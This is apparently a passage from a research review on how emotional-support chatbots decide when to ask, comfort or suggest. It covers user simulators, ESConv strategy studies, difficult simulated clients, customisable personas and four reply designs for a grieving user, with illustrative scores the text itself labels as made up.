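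Training against the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. Training against the simulator that had learned from real messages gave a win rate of 58.1% over the original. Using a larger model to play the user didn't reliably help, probably because it wrote more fluently without behaving more like a person.

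CollabLLM's simulated user was also a role-playing model, and real users did prefer the resulting assistant. Suh and colleagues used different models and scored conversations differently, so their result doesn't refute CollabLLM's. It does mean that an improvement measured only with a simulated user could disappear when people try the assistant.

The problem is probably worse for questions about what kind of help someone wants. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write well-organised replies, so they will usually answer the question, and few will write "idk", ignore it or close the app. In the invented example, one user in five couldn't say what they needed, which reduced the value of asking by a full point. An assistant trained with a simulator that leaves those users out would learn to overvalue asking.

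### Planning when to question, comfort or suggest

Other researchers have trained models to choose what to do next in an emotional conversation. Many use ESConv, the corpus of support chats between crowd workers, because it labels the supporters' turns with eight strategies, including asking a question, reassuring and making a suggestion.

A question may only prove useful several turns after it is asked. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*. Their system, AFlow, explores a tree of possible conversations in which each branch starts with a different strategy. One model plays the person seeking help, another writes the supporter's replies and a third scores them. The system passes the later scores back to the earlier choices, so a question's score can reflect the conversation it led to.

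On ESConv, AFlow chose the same strategy as the human supporter 65.1% of the time, compared with 58.4% for GPT-4o and 61.2% for Claude 3.5, a modest gain over general models from 2024. These figures cover all eight strategies together, so the gain could come from better-timed suggestions rather than better-timed questions.

People often do more than one thing in a turn, such as sympathising and then asking a question. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) found two or more strategies in 17.7% of ESConv's supporter turns. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to combine strategies and tested it in 130 conversations in which GPT-5 played the distressed person. GPT-5 also judged whether that person's distress had eased enough within ten turns.

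The best version succeeded in 52 of 130 conversations, while a version limited to one strategy per turn succeeded in 18. Most of that difference came from training the best version to reason about the person's situation before replying, and from further training with reinforcement learning. Without those additions, the two versions that could combine strategies succeeded in 23 and 21 conversations. A gain of three to five conversations is weak evidence that combining strategies helps.

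In the same test, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model never succeeded as supporters. An eight-billion-parameter model is unlikely to comfort people so much better than they do. GPT-5 matched the human supporter's exact strategies in only 0.67% of turns, while picking one of the eight strategies at random would have matched about 10%. GPT-5 was probably writing a different kind of reply from the crowd workers, perhaps combining more strategies, and got no credit for it. Three human annotators preferred the new models to the single-strategy version, but they didn't rate the general models.

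In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that large general models coped better with difficult help-seekers than specialised emotional-support models did. They first had eight experienced counsellors each play difficult clients with three Chinese-language systems. The counsellors complained that many systems offered a line of empathy and then advice, without exploring what the person felt or how the problem had arisen. The systems also struggled to draw out clients who said little.

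The team then built a simulated client who could be withdrawn, resistant or volatile, and tested 17 systems with it. Among other things, they measured whether each system used open questions, reflections and summaries to help the client clarify the problem before making suggestions. GPT-5.4 scored highest on this measure, with only 2.04 out of 5, followed by Claude 4.6 Sonnet with 1.92. GPT-5.4 scored 1.52 for improving the client's mood, 69% lower than with an ordinary simulated client.

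An AI judge gave these scores, and the simulator had a 30% chance at each turn of making the client's mood worse, whatever the assistant wrote, so the scores don't show how often the assistant would fail with real people. But the size of the fall shows how much an evaluation depends on a cooperative client. AFlow and the models that combine strategies have the same weakness, since both used conversations with simulated clients.

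One of GPT-5.4's conversations suggests that good timing might involve adjusting to the client's reactions. GPT-5.4 began with an exploratory question, which may have been a mistake, as the client rejected it and asked for concrete help. GPT-5.4 acknowledged the mismatch and gave specific guidance. When the client later argued that its suggested wording would never work on their mother, it stopped adding advice and proposed setting boundaries instead of trying to persuade her. By contrast, EmoLLM, a specialised model, kept recommending patience and better communication after its client had called such advice impractical.

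Difficult simulated clients can also help train models. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 2,000 support conversations, half with ordinary clients and half with difficult ones, and trained a small Qwen model on them. Its score for first exploring the problem rose from 1.36 to 1.94, close to Claude 4.6 Sonnet's. Training on either half alone produced a smaller gain.

### Letting users set the style

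An assistant wouldn't need to ask what kind of help someone wants if that person had already chosen it. For *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) built ChatLab, a website where people could write a description of the chatbot they wanted to talk to and choose its voice and picture. The team recruited 22 people in mainland China who were at least moderately lonely, and interviewed them after they had used ChatLab for seven to ten days.

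The participants created 118 personas, and most made more than one. A finance student under academic pressure had the chatbot play her PhD supervisor to work out what the supervisor expected. When she felt lonely, she had it play an affectionate little daughter. Another student switched between a career planner, a friend and a boyfriend. A person who chooses a career planner or a friend has mostly indicated, before the conversation starts, whether they want advice or someone to listen.

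The variety suggests that a single permanent setting would serve many people badly. If the bereaved user chose "just listen" on Monday, that setting could be wrong on Thursday, when they have to agree the funeral bill. Participants probably changed their settings more often than people normally would, because the researchers encouraged them to experiment and sent daily reminders. Even so, one participant left the chatbot uncustomised for 38 of his 46 exchanges. Participants also wanted help to make customising easier, and someone three weeks into grief is unlikely to write a character description for the chatbot before talking to it.

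Two buttons under the reply, such as "Ideas" and "Just listen", would take less effort and could change with each conversation. The user could also ignore them more easily than a direct question. But they would look more like a form, and someone who wants both would have no obvious choice. ChatLab had no such buttons, and Zheng, Li and colleagues didn't set out to measure whether customising made anyone feel better. A fair test would compare buttons, a stored preference and a direct question with an assistant that has none of them.

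### Four replies to the bereaved user

The message about the mother and brother allows at least four designs.

| Design | What the assistant might write | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | "Would you like to think about what to do about your brother, or would you rather just talk?" | The user doesn't know, or needed some kindness first |
| Acknowledge and then ask | "I'm so sorry. Three weeks is very recent, and his silence must make it lonelier. Would you rather talk about your mum, or think about what to say to him?" | The user can't choose, or every later reply follows the same pattern |
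| Listen with an optional offer | "I'm so sorry. I'd like to hear about her, if you feel like talking. I can also help with ideas about your brother whenever you want them." | The user needs practical help but doesn't take up the offer |
| Infer and correct later | "I'm so sorry. A short note that doesn't ask for a reply might be an easy way to reach your brother." | The guess is wrong and the user doesn't object |

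Research on factual questions and writing tasks shows that a good question can improve the response, which supports asking first. But this research gives little reason to ask before offering any sympathy. People in Feng's experiment were more willing to follow advice when support came before inquiry than when it came after, though the inquiry was about the problem, not the kind of help they wanted. Asking first suits someone who comes to the assistant for a practical purpose and leaves out a detail.

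Acknowledging first and then asking follows Feng's order and adds a sentence or two to the reply. Human supporters regularly combine strategies in one turn, though the 17.7% in ESConv includes every combination, not only this one. The Manchester and Durham experiments suggest that the acknowledgement may not achieve much by itself, but with it, a user who ignores the question has still received a kind reply. The pattern becomes a problem when the assistant repeats it, as the counselling model trained on psychologists' choices did with its menus.

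Listening and offering optional help requires the least from the user. This approach resembles the specific offers that people recommend making to the bereaved, and OpenAI's advice to state an assumption that the user can correct. The evidence for listening is mixed, since the comforting message in Batenburg and Das's experiment had little effect, but that message was generic. The greater risk is that a user who has to settle a bill by Friday takes the offer as politeness and never mentions the bill.

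Inferring works best when the message contains good cues. GPT-5.6 picked up subtle cues in venting posts, and a specific suggestion can itself be comforting. The bereaved user's message has few cues, so the assistant would depend on correcting itself. GPT-5.4 did this well when its simulated client complained, but real users may object less clearly or leave. If they leave, the assistant has no chance to correct itself, and the developer sees a complete answer with no complaint in the log.

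The invented scores from earlier help show when asking works better than guessing. Half the users wanted listening, help that fitted scored 9, and help that didn't fit scored about 4. If one user in five can't answer the question and asking lowers the score by one point, asking averages 7. An assistant that guesses without asking would match that average if it guessed right 60% of the time, or less often if it recovered well from wrong guesses.

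Listening with an offer averages 6.5 if nobody accepts the offer. If accepting it lowers the score by one point, as asking does, because the practical help comes a turn later, this design overtakes asking when a quarter of the users who wanted something other than listening accept. If accepting and asking each lower the score by only half a point, nearly half of those users would have to accept. These numbers are made up, but a developer could measure the real ones by giving each design to a random share of consenting users. The developer would count how many accept the offer and ask users the next day whether the conversation had given them what they needed.
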